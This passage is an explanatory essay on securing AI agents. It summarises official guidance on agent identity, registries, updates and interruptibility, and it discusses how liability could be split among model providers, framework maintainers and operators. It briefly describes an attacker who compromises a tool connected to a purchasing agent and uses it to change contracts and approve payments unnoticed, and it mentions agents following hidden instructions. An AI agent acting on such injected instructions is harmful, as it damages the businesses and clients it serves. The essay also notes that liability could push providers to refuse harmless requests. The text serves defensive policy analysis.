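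The advice on identity is the most specific. Each agent should have its own keys. The operator should keep a register of agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any that are not registered. Keys should expire when a job is finished, and agents should not be able to change their own permissions. In one of the guidance's examples, a purchasing agent has broad access to finance and email. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took the actions.

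On updates, the agencies recommend checking that outside components are current, allowing only approved versions of tools, and keeping a way to restore a version known to work. They set no deadline for installing fixes and no minimum support period.

They want people to be able to interrupt an agent in the middle of a task, and they want agents to stop and ask when uncertain. There is no section on retiring an agent. Comparing the register with the running agents would reveal unregistered agents, but it would miss registered agents that nobody needs any more.

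The agencies also suggest having several agents check each other's work, but don't warn that agents built on related models may make the same mistakes. Their most cautious advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but few businesses that want an agent for sensitive work, such as preparing the payroll, are likely to follow it.

The UK government's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, published in January 2025, fills some of the gaps. Under the code, developers should test a major update as if it were a new version, and whoever decommissions a system should securely delete its data and configuration. In August 2025, the US agency NIST proposed writing security controls for AI systems, with separate sets for single agents and for groups of agents.

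None of this official advice binds private companies, but it may still have some legal effect. A court deciding whether a business was careless could consider whether it ignored well-known advice. A large customer can also write the advice into a contract.

### Who should have the duty?

A common principle in the economics of law places a duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. No single party can do that for every kind of agent failure, so each party should probably be responsible for what it controls. The company that provides a rented assistant could be responsible for nearly everything except the access its customer grants. Responsibility for self-hosted agents has to be divided.

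The case for making model providers responsible is that they are few and have money and expertise. If one makes its model better at resisting hidden instructions, every agent on that model benefits, including those whose owners never update anything. However, a provider doesn't know what an agent run by someone else is allowed to do. The same mistake may misfile an invoice in one office and empty a bank account in another. A provider that had to pay for both would have reason to inspect its customers' work closely or refuse many harmless requests. Providers also can't protect agents that run on downloaded copies of their models.

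Framework maintainers choose the default settings, and most owners will keep them or make the same changes. A maintainer can require a login or turn on a sandbox for everyone at once. But many maintainers are unpaid volunteers, and the threat of large legal claims could make them abandon their software, leaving its users without fixes. The EU's lighter rules for open-source stewards are a reasonable response. Companies that make money from the framework then have the full duty to secure it, but nobody has that duty when an owner installs the free version directly.

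Operators decide what the agent may do and benefit from its work. Only the accounting firm knows whether its assistant needs to send payments, and it can remove that permission at no cost. Making operators responsible would also protect clients and suppliers, who have no say in how the firm sets up its agent. But a small firm can't judge how well a model resists hidden instructions or keep up with every security advisory. Camera owners have been expected to secure their own devices for ten years, and that has failed. It would therefore be fair to make small operators responsible for choices they can understand, such as which accounts the agent can use, who approves payments and when its access ends.
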